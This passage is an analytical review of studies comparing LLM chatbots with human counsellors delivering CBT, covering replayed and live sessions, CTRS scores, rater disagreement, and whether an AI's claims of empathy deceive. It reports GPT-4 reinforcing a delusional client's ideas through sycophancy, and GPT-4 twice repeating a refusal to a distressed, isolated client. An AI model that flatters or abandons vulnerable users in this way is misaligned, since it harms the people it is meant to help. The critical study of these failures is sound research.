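The fifth step had large effects, as shown by the case of a new father who came to talk about an unexpected panic attack. The human counsellor asked how worried he had been beforehand, then whether the child he had mentioned was new to the family. He said she was seven months old. The counsellor congratulated him, mentioned also expecting a first child, and remarked that even a welcome baby brings new responsibility. The client then explained that in his culture a mother and newborn spend 40 days at the maternal grandmother's home. He had defied the custom by staying with them, and now his own mother felt that he had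 been taken advantage of.

GPT-4 also received the message in which he mentioned a child, but it never asked whether the child was new. The researchers therefore withheld what he had revealed in answer to the human's question, including the 40 days. They reasoned that he would not have disclosed it without being asked, and that supplying it would have given GPT-4 the benefit of a human's curiosity. As a result, the GPT-4 session addressed his panic but missed the family conflict behind it.

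This rule is reasonable, but it meant GPT-4 could lose information the human had uncovered and couldn't uncover anything new, because the client was no longer there to answer. Suppose Samir's human counsellor had asked about his father, and an LLM instead asked what he thought the pounding in his chest meant. That is an excellent question for panic, but the transcript contains no answer to it. Samir's next message would still be about his father, and the LLM's question would seem unproductive.

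Replaying real client messages may have affected the results. Iftikhar and colleagues report that the LLM often seemed "passive when clients failed to answer direct questions", but replayed clients are bound to leave direct questions unanswered, since they were replying to somebody else. Collaboration is also hard to judge fairly, because a replayed client can't agree to a plan, correct a bad summary or complain that the replies are too long.

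Other parts of the method helped the LLM. The researchers repaired its misunderstandings, and the client's messages came from a conversation that a person had already steered through the steps of CBT. If an hour of joking with the human counsellor had made a client more open, some of that openness would have carried over into the LLM's version. The choice of sessions probably helped the humans, though, because the platform asked clients for consent only after their sessions, and those who were unhappy with a session may have been less willing to share it.

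The researchers acknowledge that real clients would likely have answered the LLM differently. They accepted this limitation to avoid testing an unproven program on distressed people. A digital mental health company had already been criticized for using an LLM without clearly telling its users. Live sessions avoid this limitation because the client responds to the LLM directly. In one set of 65 live sessions, described in PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, an LLM counsellor reached the CTRS threshold of 40 in 30 sessions, and its overall score was slightly below 40.

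### What the psychologists could guess

Two CBT-trained psychologists judged both sets of sessions for the first preprint, and three psychologists did so for the published study. Nobody told them which session in a pair came from a person. But the survey for the first preprint described each pair as one human and one AI session, and it included a question about what had seemed different from what a human might ask. The human sessions were probably easy to identify, because counsellors mentioned husbands and pregnancies, and one took a break to feed a neighbour's dog.

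One psychologist wrote that a missing response to sadness was one of "the biggest giveaways", and added that an AI "can basically never portray empathy because AI cannot feel it". The second remark expresses a general belief about AI more than an observation about the transcript. A rater who holds this belief will struggle to credit an LLM's words with any empathy, so some of the harsher comments on the LLM's empathy may reflect that belief.

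### Empathy and culture

The comments still describe differences that a reader can check against the transcripts. Human counsellors chatted, joked and talked about themselves. One client had been declining invitations and felt that friends now saw them as untrustworthy. The counsellor replied that they had been in a similar situation and knew how bad it feels not to want to do anything. The psychologists thought that self-disclosure was necessary in that session and that it did more than CBT techniques alone would have.

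GPT-4 mostly responded to distress by restating it. According to one comment, when a client expressed sadness, GPT-4 summarised the topic and then analysed it in CBT terms. The psychologists found the restatements repetitive and thought GPT-4 used them instead of engaging with what the client was going through.

The difference between the two counsellors could be subtle, as in their summaries for a client who had quarrelled with his or her father about money. GPT-4 correctly listed the event, the thought that the father was controlling, the frustration and the lashing out. The human counsellor included all this and added that the client then thought "I can't communicate normally with my family" and felt regret, both of which led to more of the same behaviour. CBT therapists look for this kind of cycle, so the more empathic summary was also better CBT. However, GPT-4 may not have received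 every message that the human was drawing on.

The psychologists gave their warmest praise to the way counsellors handled culture. One client from the Global South was under family and cultural pressures less common in Western societies, and had found that raising the subject usually ended with both sides sulking. The counsellor acknowledged that culture and upbringing can make such things hard to talk about, and later drew a parallel with a husband whose culture expects him to provide. One psychologist was impressed that the conversation about culture was "organic and unforced". In another session, a counsellor helped a client find a new thought that respected the client's religion and had the client repeat it several times. A psychologist called this session one of the best so far.

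Iftikhar and colleagues found nothing comparable in the LLM's sessions. They attribute this to both the model's failure to ask deeper questions and its lack of cultural sensitivity. The new father's case is good evidence that GPT-4 didn't ask, and cultural responsiveness begins with noticing that there is something to ask about. But we can't tell from this case how sensitively GPT-4 would have handled the 40-day custom, because it never received that message. To find out, a researcher would have to give a model the cultural detail and examine its reply.

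### Lecturing

Both psychologists noted that the LLM's sessions lacked feedback and guided discovery. GPT-4 tended to point out a thinking error and correct it, whereas a CBT therapist would have asked the client to look for the error. One comment described a session as a lecture that summarised everything the client had written, with no sense of what was important. Another comment was that collaboration disappears when "one person has the mic for so much of the time".

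In the first preprint, the human counsellors sent 2,403 messages averaging about 26 words, and GPT-4 sent 1,145 averaging 52. The totals are almost the same, at roughly 62,000 words for the humans and 60,000 for GPT-4. GPT-4's replies seemed long because they came in large blocks that left the client fewer openings to interrupt. The human counsellors' messages were shorter partly because people often spread one thought over several texts. Because the researchers had dropped some of the clients' elaborations, GPT-4 probably accounted for a larger share of the words in its sessions than the human counsellors did in theirs.

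GPT-4 also sometimes named odd thinking errors. For the thought "I will never be enough to find love", the human session settled on black-and-white thinking, while GPT-4 offered "blaming". For "It's too late to study for an exam", GPT-4 chose "labelling", the CBT term for judging a whole person, as in "I'm an idiot". The human sessions had doubtful labels too, including "labelling" for a client who had no energy for basic tasks. A wrong label probably does less damage when the client has helped to choose it, because the client can then reject it.

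The psychologists described GPT-4's sessions as organised, easy to follow and focused on CBT, with good explanations and practical techniques such as slow breathing or a short time-out. In one summary from the first preprint, the LLM gave "more consistent, more mediocre care" than humans. Apart from the sessions GPT-4 cut short, all of its sessions scored between 30 and 50 on the CTRS, while human sessions ranged from below 25 to above 55.

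### How both kinds of counsellor did harm

The worst human sessions had faults that a prompted LLM mostly avoided. Counsellors wandered off the subject, talked too much about themselves and skipped parts of CBT or presented them in a confusing order. One used the idea of the "inner child", which a psychologist considered unscientific and outdated, to encourage thoughts that the psychologist believed were harmful. The psychologist feared the client had left worse off.

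Over-validation occurred in both LLM and human sessions. In one session, GPT-4 went along with the ideas of a client who seemed out of touch with reality, and reinforced them. Iftikhar and colleagues link this to sycophancy, the known tendency of LLMs to agree with their users. A human counsellor did much the same with a lonely client who wrote that weed was the only thing that helped, and asked what else a person could do when that was all they had. The counsellor, who had already suggested that society was to blame for the client's burden, answered that this made sense. The psychologist thought the belief made no sense at all and commented "that's the depression talking". The psychologist would have preferred a reply that named how depressed and stuck the client seemed without agreeing that nothing else was left.

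The study describes only a few cases of over-validation by peer counsellors and by LLMs, so it doesn't show which of them over-validate more. A peer counsellor's wish to be kind seems to lead to the same mistake as an LLM's training.

In two sessions GPT-4 stopped helping, once with a client who talked about self-harm and once with a client who was isolated and struggling with addiction. In one of these sessions, it advised the client to talk to a professional or someone they trusted. The client replied that they had no therapist, or really anyone, and asked to keep talking, but GPT-4 sent the same message again. The psychologists agreed that it was right not to attempt treatment, but thought it should have explained its limits kindly and given a resource such as 988, the American crisis line. One psychologist pointed out that the client had been describing rejection and abandonment and then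 experienced both in the session.

Human counsellors continued such sessions, though they had no clinical training for it. One made self-harm seem normal by treating it as a common response to stress. A psychologist called this a serious issue, though the client at least still had someone to talk to.

These refusals seem to have come from restrictions built into GPT-4 at the time, not from the CBT prompt. Developers can change such restrictions, so this finding may apply less to other models than the finding about missed questions.

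### Three versions of the scores

In the first preprint, the two psychologists did not both score the humans higher on relational skill, though the abstract alone might suggest that they did. The table gives average scores for the human sessions first, then the LLM sessions.

| | Psychologist 1, first preprint | Psychologist 2, first preprint | Overall average, second preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
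| Understanding | 4.15 / 3.59 | 3.41 / 4.33 | 4.4 / 3.4 |
| Interpersonal Effectiveness | 4.22 / 3.15 | 2.70 / 4.11 | |
| Collaboration | 3.85 / 2.78 | 3.26 / 4.07 | 4.12 / 2.9 |
| Guided Discovery | 3.74 / 2.30 | 2.89 / 3.74 | 3.9 / 2.5 |
| Agenda | 3.41 / 3.33 | 2.37 / 3.93 | 2.4 / 3.2 |
| Total out of 66 | 42.07 / 33.85 | 28.78 / 42.11 | |

The two psychologists practise CBT in the same office, but Psychologist 1 scored the humans about eight points higher and Psychologist 2 scored the LLM about thirteen points higher. Psychologist 2 also preferred the LLM in 74% of the pairs and the human in only 4%. Averaged across both psychologists, the LLM's total was slightly higher, at 38.0 against 35.4 for the humans.

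The two psychologists disagreed about what makes a good session. Psychologist 1 valued self-disclosure and saw GPT-4's long explanations as lecturing, while Psychologist 2 saw the explanations as sound CBT and the self-disclosure as unprofessional. This helps explain why, although both agreed that the human sessions "had much more warmth, empathy, and shared understanding", Psychologist 2 scored the humans far lower on Interpersonal Effectiveness. That item also covers professionalism, so stopping to feed a dog would count against a counsellor. The shared verdict on warmth is probably the study's most credible finding about empathy, because the psychologist who usually preferred the LLM agreed with the one who didn't.

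In the second preprint, the humans lead clearly on Understanding, Collaboration and Guided Discovery, while the LLM leads on Agenda. The change is large. If the researchers had only averaged in a third psychologist's scores and left the first two's unchanged, the third would have had to give the humans about 5.6 out of 6 for Understanding and the LLM about 2.3. They may have changed raters or had sessions scored again. Either way, the direction of the gap depended on who was rating.

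Agreement between raters was also poor. In the second preprint, the ICC for Interpersonal Effectiveness in the human sessions was only 0.26. In the first, the ICC for Understanding in the human sessions was 0.10, and the two psychologists' scores differed by 1.6 points on average, more than the one-point lead that humans had on Understanding in the second preprint.

Iftikhar and colleagues left all of these scores out of the published paper. They argue, as they had begun to in the first preprint, that a scale designed to measure human competence may not be appropriate for an AI, given how widely the ratings varied. The scale includes items on warmth and genuineness, which they think an LLM doesn't have. It also has no item for the failures that alarmed the psychologists most, such as abandoning a client who mentions self-harm.

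The argument from variation is weaker than it looks. In the first preprint, the psychologists agreed more on the LLM's total scores (an ICC of 0.70) than on the humans' (0.50), so the scale was less reliable for the humans it was designed to rate. A better reason for caution is that it is unclear what "genuineness" means for a program. Leaving out the numbers avoids false precision, but makes it harder for readers of the published paper to see that one psychologist mostly preferred the LLM.

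The written comments can still show that a failure occurred, and often how. Anyone can read the transcript and see that GPT-4 sent a distressed client the same refusal twice, or that it never asked about the new father's child. The comments can't show how common these failures were, because the researchers grouped them by theme instead of counting them, and they are limited evidence of how newer models would do. The same group has since used the LLM sessions to develop a framework of ethical risks, for which it matters more whether a failure occurred than how often.

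### Whether a program can honestly write "I understand"

The psychologists objected to more than the quality of an LLM's warmth. Human counsellors built much of their rapport through self-disclosure, and Psychologist 1 argued that an LLM couldn't copy this without deceiving the client, because it has no self to disclose. Iftikhar and colleagues extend the argument to ordinary sympathy. They take empathy to mean consciously engaging with another person's suffering and imagining what it is like to have that person's thoughts and feelings, and they hold that a program has neither the consciousness nor the self that this requires. On this view, "I understand", or even "I'm sorry that happened", is untrue when a program writes it, and they doubt that more data or fine-tuning would solve the problem.

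They also expect practical harm. Clients who believe the counsellor cares may expect acceptance that isn't there, and may then give more weight to its agreement when it over-validates and feel the loss more when it ends the session.

*Computer says "No"* (Curry, 2022) argues that empathy is probably unique to humans, so a system that feigns it is in effect feigning humanity, even if it never claims to be a person. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) discusses whether artificial empathy could ever be authentic, and notes that the sociologist Sherry Turkle has long opposed machines that feign emotion. It also discusses the idea that authenticity depends on how a thing came about as well as on its features, much as a replica castle is more convincing if its builders used the old techniques. By that test, future machines might have authentic empathy if it arose through something like the human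 process. GPT-4 would be a poor candidate because it learned to write sympathetic sentences by predicting text.

One reply is that nobody is deceived if the client knows they are talking to a program. Some of what people mean by empathy is also outward behaviour, which a program can provide without pretending to feel anything. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) asked participants to define empathy, and their answers included encouraging words, a non-judgemental tone and practical help.

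But people can still be affected by warmth they know is simulated. Curry cites older research in which people treated computers as though they were human. The client who seemed out of touch with reality would presumably have found it especially hard to keep in mind that the warmth was simulated, and the worry about misplaced trust is most serious for such clients.

Human therapists also sometimes say "I understand" out of habit, when they are tired or don't understand at all, and we don't usually call this deception. Those who accept the argument treat the two cases differently because a therapist is capable of understanding and the client can reasonably hold them to it, whereas a program never understands when it uses the phrase.

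Another option is to change the wording. Psychologist 1 suggested that an LLM could tell a burnt-out student that such feelings are common and that it interacts with many people who have them at that time of the school year. This avoids inventing a self, but an LLM with no memory of its other conversations has no such experience to report. "Many students describe burnout at this time of year" would be safer.

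Honest wording can also be hard on the person receiving it. In a conversation from *SAFE-Teen* (2026), an evaluation of chatbot safety in adolescent mental health conversations, a teen asks a chatbot to write "I love you" once, without explanations. The chatbot declines to present the words as its own feeling and offers alternatives, including "You are loved." The teen keeps asking, and adds "i know what you are already". The teen seems to understand that they are talking to a chatbot, and the repeated disclaimers may have felt like repeated rejection. The chatbot also had no way of knowing whether "You are loved", which it offered as the honest alternative, was true.

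The argument from deception therefore seems strongest against a program's claims about its own feelings and experiences, and it is much weaker against attentive questions. The new father's counsellor asked whether his child was a recent addition, linked her to his sense of responsibility and recognised how hard it can be to defy one's culture. Only the last of these drew on anything like personal experience. An LLM could have asked about his daughter without misleading him.

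## Live sessions scored on the scale used for human therapists

In a live session, the client can answer the counsellor's questions and correct its summaries, which the clients in the replayed sessions could not do. But each counsellor receives different messages, so differences in their scores may be partly due to the clients.

Researchers have run few such sessions. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) covers 66 studies of general-purpose models, found in a search up to March 2026. Of these, 37 used invented cases or simulations, 22 ran models on existing records, and only seven were prospective, a category that includes any live interaction with a model as well as use in real clinics. Four of the seven concerned treatment and support: chatbot conversations for anxiety, a journaling aid, feedback on suicide-prevention role-plays,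 and exercises from psychotherapy training. None of the four compared a CBT session led by an LLM with one led by a person. The review excluded specialised and fine-tuned systems, so it would miss a study of a purpose-built product.

Three studies outside those four did score live, typed CBT sessions on the CTRS, and their results look contradictory. A psychiatrist scored higher than ChatGPT-3.5, another chatbot scored about as high as the humans in the better published studies, and LLMs with extra clinical software scored higher than licensed therapists.

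### One psychiatrist and one chatbot session

*Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT-3.5* (Acevedo, Aneja and colleagues, 2025) compared a psychiatrist with ChatGPT-3.5, each treating a role-playing patient in the same clinical scenario. According to Psychiatric News' *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025), each session lasted 45 minutes, and the psychiatrist, who was experienced in CBT, typed in Zoom's chat window without video or audio. The human session's transcript therefore left out no tone of voice. The psychiatrist's experience also makes this a harder comparison for the model than one with the peer counsellors whom Iftikhar and colleagues studied.

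The researchers surveyed 208 mental health professionals and trainees, of whom 75 finished. These 75 read both transcripts without knowing that AI was involved and scored them on the CTRS.

| Share of raters giving a high mark | Psychiatrist | ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Very skilful | 43% | 16% |
| Agenda | 52% | 28% |
| Feedback | 29% | 9% |
| Guided discovery | 24% | 12% |
| Understanding the patient's internal reality | 36% | 19% |

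These figures are shares of raters, not average scores, so they show little about the middle of the scale. More than half of the raters didn't consider the psychiatrist very skilful either.

The last row shows the psychiatrist ahead by 17 percentage points in understanding the patient's internal reality, one of the two items closest to empathy. With a p-value of 0.004, the difference is statistically significant by the usual cut-off of 0.05. It is also wider than the gap for guided discovery, which Acevedo and colleagues count as a clear advantage for the human. They nevertheless describe the two counsellors as similar on this item, probably because they appear to have required a p-value below 0.001. The American Psychiatric Association's *New Research* (2025), a press release, repeats that description.

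The written comments support the same conclusion. Raters saw some signs of empathy in ChatGPT's replies but found them generic, and they faulted it more often for asking too few questions or not following up. David Gratzer, a psychiatrist who summarised the paper for his newsletter, quotes a rater who found plenty of suggestions for practising mindfulness but nothing on how the patient could fit them into daily life. Seven percent of raters thought the human psychiatrist's session stuck too rigidly to its agenda and missed chances to respond to the patient.

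Some raters wrote that the therapist sounded like an AI program, so hiding the source didn't work on everyone. Most raters were also inexperienced. Gratzer reports that 72% were medical or allied health students and 3%, about two people, were psychiatrists. More than a third did not describe themselves as even somewhat familiar with CBT. Inexperienced raters can notice a cold or confusing reply, but their scores for strategy or guided discovery are harder to trust.

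A larger problem is that there was only one transcript from each counsellor. Seventy-five raters can show fairly well which of two transcripts people prefer, but not which counsellor is better, because any counsellor has good and bad sessions. Among the community therapists in Goldberg and colleagues' sample, CTRS totals had a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the psychiatrist and ChatGPT were equally good on average and their sessions varied that much, the difference between one session from each would have a standard deviation of 11 × √2, or about 16 points. A single psychiatrist's scores probably vary less than those of several hundred therapists, but some variation would remain, and only more sessions could average it out.

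The model was already old when the paper came out. Gratzer points out that ChatGPT had reached version 5 by then and wonders whether a similar study in a couple of years would be as lopsided. Acevedo and colleagues limit their conclusion to "this specific implementation of AI".

### Sixty-five sessions and an average from the literature

A better estimate requires many sessions with different clients. In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues (2026) ran 65 live sessions, 30 of which reached the CTRS threshold of 40. According to PsyPost, the clients were university students with mild to moderate distress, such as worry, perfectionism or anxiety about giving presentations. The researchers excluded students with severe distress or a diagnosed disorder. Each student came in person and exchanged typed messages with the chatbot for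 30 minutes, with an average of 49 messages per session.

The chatbot ran on a local computer, so it could not have been GPT-4, which OpenAI has never released for others to host. A second model monitored the conversation and the time. It signaled when the main model should move from establishing a connection to working out the problem, then to an intervention, and finally to a polite close.

This arrangement keeps a session in good order but doesn't guarantee good judgement. If Samir mentions his father's perfect attendance record twelve minutes in, the second model might correctly indicate that it is time to identify the problem. The main model's reply must still treat the remark about his father as the problem, or at least close to it.

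Trained graduate students scored the transcripts. The chatbot's total score varied a great deal between sessions, which surprised the researchers. 46% of its sessions passed, which is not obviously worse than the rate for human therapists. The researchers put the human average at 40.3, and if human scores were spread evenly around that figure, about half of human sessions would pass.

That human average came from a meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier studies. Herbener and colleagues found 18 studies that had used the same scale on human practitioners and included 17 in the main comparison. They expressed the gap as *d*, the difference in average scores divided by the standard deviation. A negative value means the chatbot scored lower.

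| Human studies in the comparison | Number of studies | *d* | Approximate gap in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | −0.296 | −2.2 | 0.020 |
| High methodological quality | 6 | −0.083 | −0.6 | 0.506 |
| Medium methodological quality | 5 | +0.516 | +3.8 | below 0.001 |

The 2.2-point gap is the difference between the human average of 40.3 and the chatbot's adjusted average of 38.1. It implies a standard deviation of about 7.4 points, and the other two figures in that column are calculated assuming the same standard deviation.

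The chatbot's overall deficit must come mostly from the six studies outside the high-quality and medium-quality groups. If every study counted equally, the chatbot would have trailed the humans in those six by about 1.2 standard deviations, or nearly nine points. This estimate is rough, because a meta-analysis normally weights some studies more than others. The therapists in those six studies may have been exceptionally skilled, or the raters may have been generous, which is a real possibility if these were the weakest studies, as seems likely.

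That makes the comparison with the six best studies more informative, though it does not show that the chatbot and the humans were equal. A *d* of −0.083 with a p-value of 0.506 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.33 to +0.16. The chatbot could plausibly have scored anywhere from about two and a half points below the humans to about one point above them, so the data are still consistent with a deficit as large as the overall one.

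All of these comparisons are indirect, because one set of raters scored the chatbot and many other sets scored the humans. Differences in strictness between raters can therefore skew the comparison, as they would not if the same raters had scored both. In the first preprint by Iftikhar and colleagues, two psychologists from one office differed by about 13 points in their average scores for the same human sessions, six times the gap between Herbener's chatbot and the human average. Arthur Herbener, the study's first author, told PsyPost that raters' norms and the clients' problems could both have biased the comparison. Students worried about a presentation are probably easier to treat than many of the clients in the human studies.

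The chatbot scored higher than the human practitioners on the half of the CTRS that covers general therapeutic skills, which PsyPost describes as communicating empathy, validating feelings and working collaboratively. It scored lower on the half that covers CBT-specific skills, and had trouble identifying key beliefs, leading clients to their own discoveries, and adapting its methods to the person. Cultural responsiveness would be one way of adapting to the person, but the CTRS has no item for it, so these scores can't show whether the chatbot handled culture better or worse than the other skills.

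Some of the models' lead in general skills may come from over-validation, which could have raised their scores for warmth, though we can't tell from the published averages by how much. Herbener told PsyPost that a full assessment of LLMs might need new methods that account for sycophancy, and that challenging clients' beliefs is often important for change. A chatbot that validates every feeling but rarely finds the belief behind it would get much the same pattern of scores. Leung and colleagues describe a study in which models generated CBT-style dialogue from psychotherapy transcripts and wrote more positive replies than the human therapists had.

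### Adding a cognitive layer to the model

If LLMs are fluent but weak at CBT technique, a developer can try to supply the technique separately. Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues tested such a product in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance*, which the journal *Nature Medicine* published in March 2026. Their company, Limbic, sells the product.

The "cognitive layer" is software that surrounds an ordinary LLM. It combines fixed rules written by CBT clinicians with modules trained on data from patients, according to *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support LLM Performance in Psychotherapy* (2026), a blog post with almost the same title as the study. Emora Health's *An AI Outperformed Human Therapists in a Clinical Trial*, an article by a provider of children's mental health care, compares the layer to a clinical supervisor between the program and the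 patient. Together the two accounts suggest that a reply takes shape as follows:

1. The layer examines the client's message for emotion, signs of risk and clinical patterns.
2. It keeps track of the session's stage, from agenda through information gathering, problem formulation and intervention to closing, and helps select an intervention.
3. The LLM writes a draft reply.
4. The layer checks the draft and may change it before the client sees anything.

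If Samir wrote "I can't let them see me like this", such a system might classify the message as showing shame but no immediate danger, and record that the session was still at the information stage. It could then prompt the LLM to ask who "they" are instead of offering reassurance. An ordinary chatbot could ask the same question, but nothing outside the model would prompt it to.

The researchers randomly assigned 227 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety to live, unscripted text conversations with a standalone LLM, the same LLM with the layer, or a licensed CBT therapist. The LLMs were GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. Twenty-two clinicians then scored the anonymised transcripts on the CTRS without knowing who or what had led each session.

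Limbic reports that the models with the layer scored 43% higher on the CTRS than the standalone models, with about the same improvement for all four. The layered models also scored higher than the human therapists on everything the clinicians assessed, including empathy and guided discovery. In a press release, *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, Limbic adds that clinicians preferred the layered version to the standalone one 82.7% of the time on criteria such as structure, clinical reasoning and avoiding harm.

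The strongest part of the study is the comparison between a model with the layer and the same model without it. Participants were randomly assigned to one version or the other, and the same group of clinicians scored both. A large difference in scores is therefore good evidence that the software around a model matters a great deal, and that a result for "GPT-4" or "Claude" depends on how the model was set up.

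"43% higher" is hard to interpret without the standalone models' average score. If that average was 28, the layered models averaged 40, which is just at the threshold, but if it was 40, they averaged 57, which few human therapists reach. The standalone average cannot have been above 46, because 43% more would exceed the maximum of 66. Limbic's summary and press release don't report the averages, the scores for individual items, or how closely the clinicians agreed.

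They also leave out how the standalone models compared with the therapists, which is the comparison that matters most to someone using a general chatbot. If the standalone models averaged 30 and the layered ones 43, the therapists could have averaged 25 or 35, and the layered models would have outscored them in both cases. So the claim that AI outperformed therapists applies to LLMs with Limbic's layer, and doesn't show whether a chatbot without it would do better or worse than a therapist.

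Limbic also reports that 74.3% of the layered sessions scored above the top 10% of human ones. Its web summary links this figure to "clinician wellbeing ratings", while the press release names no scale. The human sample was also small, with 26 sessions by six therapists according to both Emora Health and the blog post. The top 10% of that sample is two or three sessions, so a couple of unusually good or bad ones could have moved the cut-off considerably.

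The average for 26 sessions is more stable. With a standard deviation of 11 points, its margin of error would be a little over four points if the sessions were independent. The actual margin is wider because sessions by the same therapist tend to be similar. A large enough lead would still exceed it, and Limbic's account suggests that the lead was large. But six therapists are a small sample of the profession, and they worked only by text, which many therapists seldom do.

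The blog post also cites the neuroscientist Michael Halassa, who objects that participants knew they were evaluating agents and were not really seeking care. Such participants may answer more readily and bring up less that is painful or hard to explain. That would probably suit a system that moves through set stages, although the human therapists had the same kind of participants.

The CTRS rewards what the layer was built to do. Clinicians designed the software to take a session through the standard parts of CBT, and raters award points for an agenda, a sensible focus and a coherent strategy. These criteria are fair, since a competent CBT therapist should do those things too, but the scores don't show how the system would handle a client who needs to abandon the plan. The newsletter Therapist Brief similarly notes that the study does not establish performance outside protocol-like exchanges,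 and asks for independent replication.

Limbic's claim about empathy is also uncertain, because a halo effect could have raised the marks for warmth in well-organised sessions. Participants themselves rated the layered agents no differently from the therapists, so they apparently didn't feel any advantage in empathy that the AI may have had.

### Why relational skill favoured humans in replayed sessions

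Compared with humans, Herbener's chatbot did better on relational skill than on CBT technique. The fixed-client study seems to show the opposite pattern. Both psychologists who judged its first set of sessions found more warmth and shared understanding in the human ones, while GPT-4's strengths were order and explanation.

The difference between the two studies' results is partly a matter of labels, because general therapeutic skills on the CTRS include agenda, feedback and pacing as well as warmth. GPT-4 also scored higher than the humans on agenda in the second preprint, and a chatbot with a second model tracking the time should do well on pacing. But PsyPost reports that Herbener's chatbot was also better at empathy and collaboration, which the labels can't explain. The two studies differed in at least five other ways that might explain it.

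| | Iftikhar and colleagues | Herbener and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | Locally hosted model |
| Instructions | One prompt based on a peer-counselling manual | A second model guides each phase |
| Human comparator | Peer counsellors with the same clients | Practitioners in earlier studies |
| Raters | Psychologists, not told which session was human | Graduate students who knew it was a chatbot |
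| Client | Messages fixed in advance | Free to respond |

**The client's freedom to respond** is the most convincing explanation for better relational scores. Students in Herbener's study could confirm that a reflection was accurate, choose between two topics or answer an unexpected question, which gave the chatbot more chances to show understanding and collaboration. ChatGPT-3.5 did worse than the psychiatrist even with a live role-player as the client, but that was one session with an older model, so it is weak evidence against this explanation.

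**The instructions** probably helped as well. GPT-4 had a carefully refined prompt but managed the whole session alone, whereas Herbener's chatbot had a separate model that determined when to build rapport and when to move on. This should raise scores for rapport and pacing more than scores for finding the right belief, and the scores followed that pattern. Limbic's layer also helps select interventions and checks replies, and its CBT-specific scores rose too. The three systems differ in many other respects, but what a developer adds to the model seems to affect which skills improve.

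It is harder to say how much the model contributed. A different or newer model might write warmer and less repetitive replies than GPT-4 did, but Limbic's experiment suggests that changing only the software around a model can greatly change its scores. Nobody has run Herbener's procedure with GPT-4, or the peer counsellors' prompt with Herbener's model, so the effect of the model can't be separated from that of the prompt and procedure.

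**The human comparator** explains the results on CBT-specific skills better than those on relational skills. Peer counsellors with a few dozen hours of training often drifted away from CBT, so an LLM could look technically competent next to them. The same LLM performance would look weaker against the many practitioners in published studies of CBT competence who have had far more training in technique. But there is no obvious reason why these practitioners would be less warm than the peer counsellors, so changing the comparator would not by itself put an LLM ahead on empathy.

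**Knowledge of the source** could have pushed the scores in either direction, because Herbener's raters knew they were scoring a machine. Some people refuse to credit a program with empathy, as one of the psychologists in the fixed-client study did. If Herbener's raters did the same, the chatbot came out ahead despite their bias. Others may judge a chatbot by a lower standard and give it credit for responding sensibly at all. Blinding is only partial when a transcript's style reveals its source, as it did for some raters of ChatGPT-3.5 and probably for many readers of the peer counsellors' jokes and personal stories.

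Researchers can control what clients believe more easily than what raters guess. In a trial of online CBT for young adults with anxiety by Huang, Wu and colleagues, participants with human counsellors believed they were talking to AI, according to Ariana Cordos's review of the manuscript. Such deception makes clients' expectations more equal, but it raises ethical questions. Scoring the transcripts would still require raters who couldn't tell human counsellors from AI.

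The severity of the clients' problems may also have affected the scores. Herbener's students had only mild difficulties, while some of the replayed clients had more serious ones, and GPT-4 refused to help two of them, which probably lowered its empathy scores. The 30-minute limit, on the other hand, may have lowered the chatbot's CBT-specific scores, because a counsellor needs time to find a central belief, examine it with the client and agree on homework. Human sessions scored on the CTRS usually run longer.

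The chatbot's better relational scores therefore seem most likely to come from clients who could reply to it and from software that guided the session, while its lower technique scores are partly due to comparison with stronger human therapists. Either conclusion could still be wrong, because raters differed by 13 points on the same sessions. A fairly easy check would be to have one group of blinded clinicians score both Herbener's transcripts and typed sessions between human therapists and similar students, and to publish the scores for each item.

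The studies disagree less about guided discovery, which most found to be a weakness of the models. ChatGPT-3.5 received half as many high marks for it as the psychiatrist, and GPT-4 trailed the peer counsellors in the second preprint. Herbener's chatbot also did poorly, even though its clients were free to reach their own conclusions, so the replay was probably not the only cause of the weakness in the replayed sessions. However, one of the two psychologists in the first preprint preferred GPT-4 on this item, and Limbic reports that its layered models beat licensed therapists on it. If independent researchers confirm Limbic's result, the poor guided discovery of earlier LLM counsellors would seem to come more from how developers set them up than from a fixed limit of the models.

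## Comparisons of single replies, and the effect of knowing the source

Single replies are much easier to compare than whole sessions. A person and a model answer the same message, so neither can score higher just by having an easier client. Raters usually don't know who wrote what, and they can rate many replies in the time it takes to read one session. Much of the evidence that language models sound more empathic than people comes from tests of this kind.

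In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions from an online forum where physicians answer the public, and had ChatGPT answer them too. Health professionals preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They rated 45.1% of its answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians' answers. But these were medical questions, and doctors answering strangers on a forum are a poor stand-in for therapists.

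Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, came closer to therapy, though they used couple therapy rather than CBT. Thirteen experts, most of them psychologists, wrote replies to short scenarios, knowing they were competing with ChatGPT. The experts voted for the best human reply to each of 18 scenarios, and the research team chose the best of several GPT-4 replies. A panel of 830 American adults then rated the replies on five items, including empathy. GPT-4's replies averaged 27.7 out of 35 and the experts' averaged 26.1.

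Hatch and colleagues report this gap as *d* = 1.63, which would be a very large effect. That value seems too high for a difference of 1.6 points, because the ratings would need a standard deviation of only about one point. The standard deviation is about three points in the team's later model of the same ratings, which would make *d* roughly 0.5.

### Danish psychologists and a locally hosted model

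*Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026) is the comparison most relevant to CBT. It examines whether an LLM could draft replies for a therapist to check and send in internet-based CBT, where patients work through exercises online and a therapist answers their written messages. A single reply is a unit of treatment in this format, so testing one makes more sense than it would for a live conversation.

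The treatment was a Danish programme for functional somatic disorder, a condition with persistent, disabling physical symptoms that no other diagnosis explains better. Three of the researchers wrote messages from invented patients and included typing errors. Four psychologists who had worked on the programme answered in Danish, and a translator translated their replies into English. The psychologists had a median of 12 years' clinical experience and spent a median of 18 minutes on each reply.

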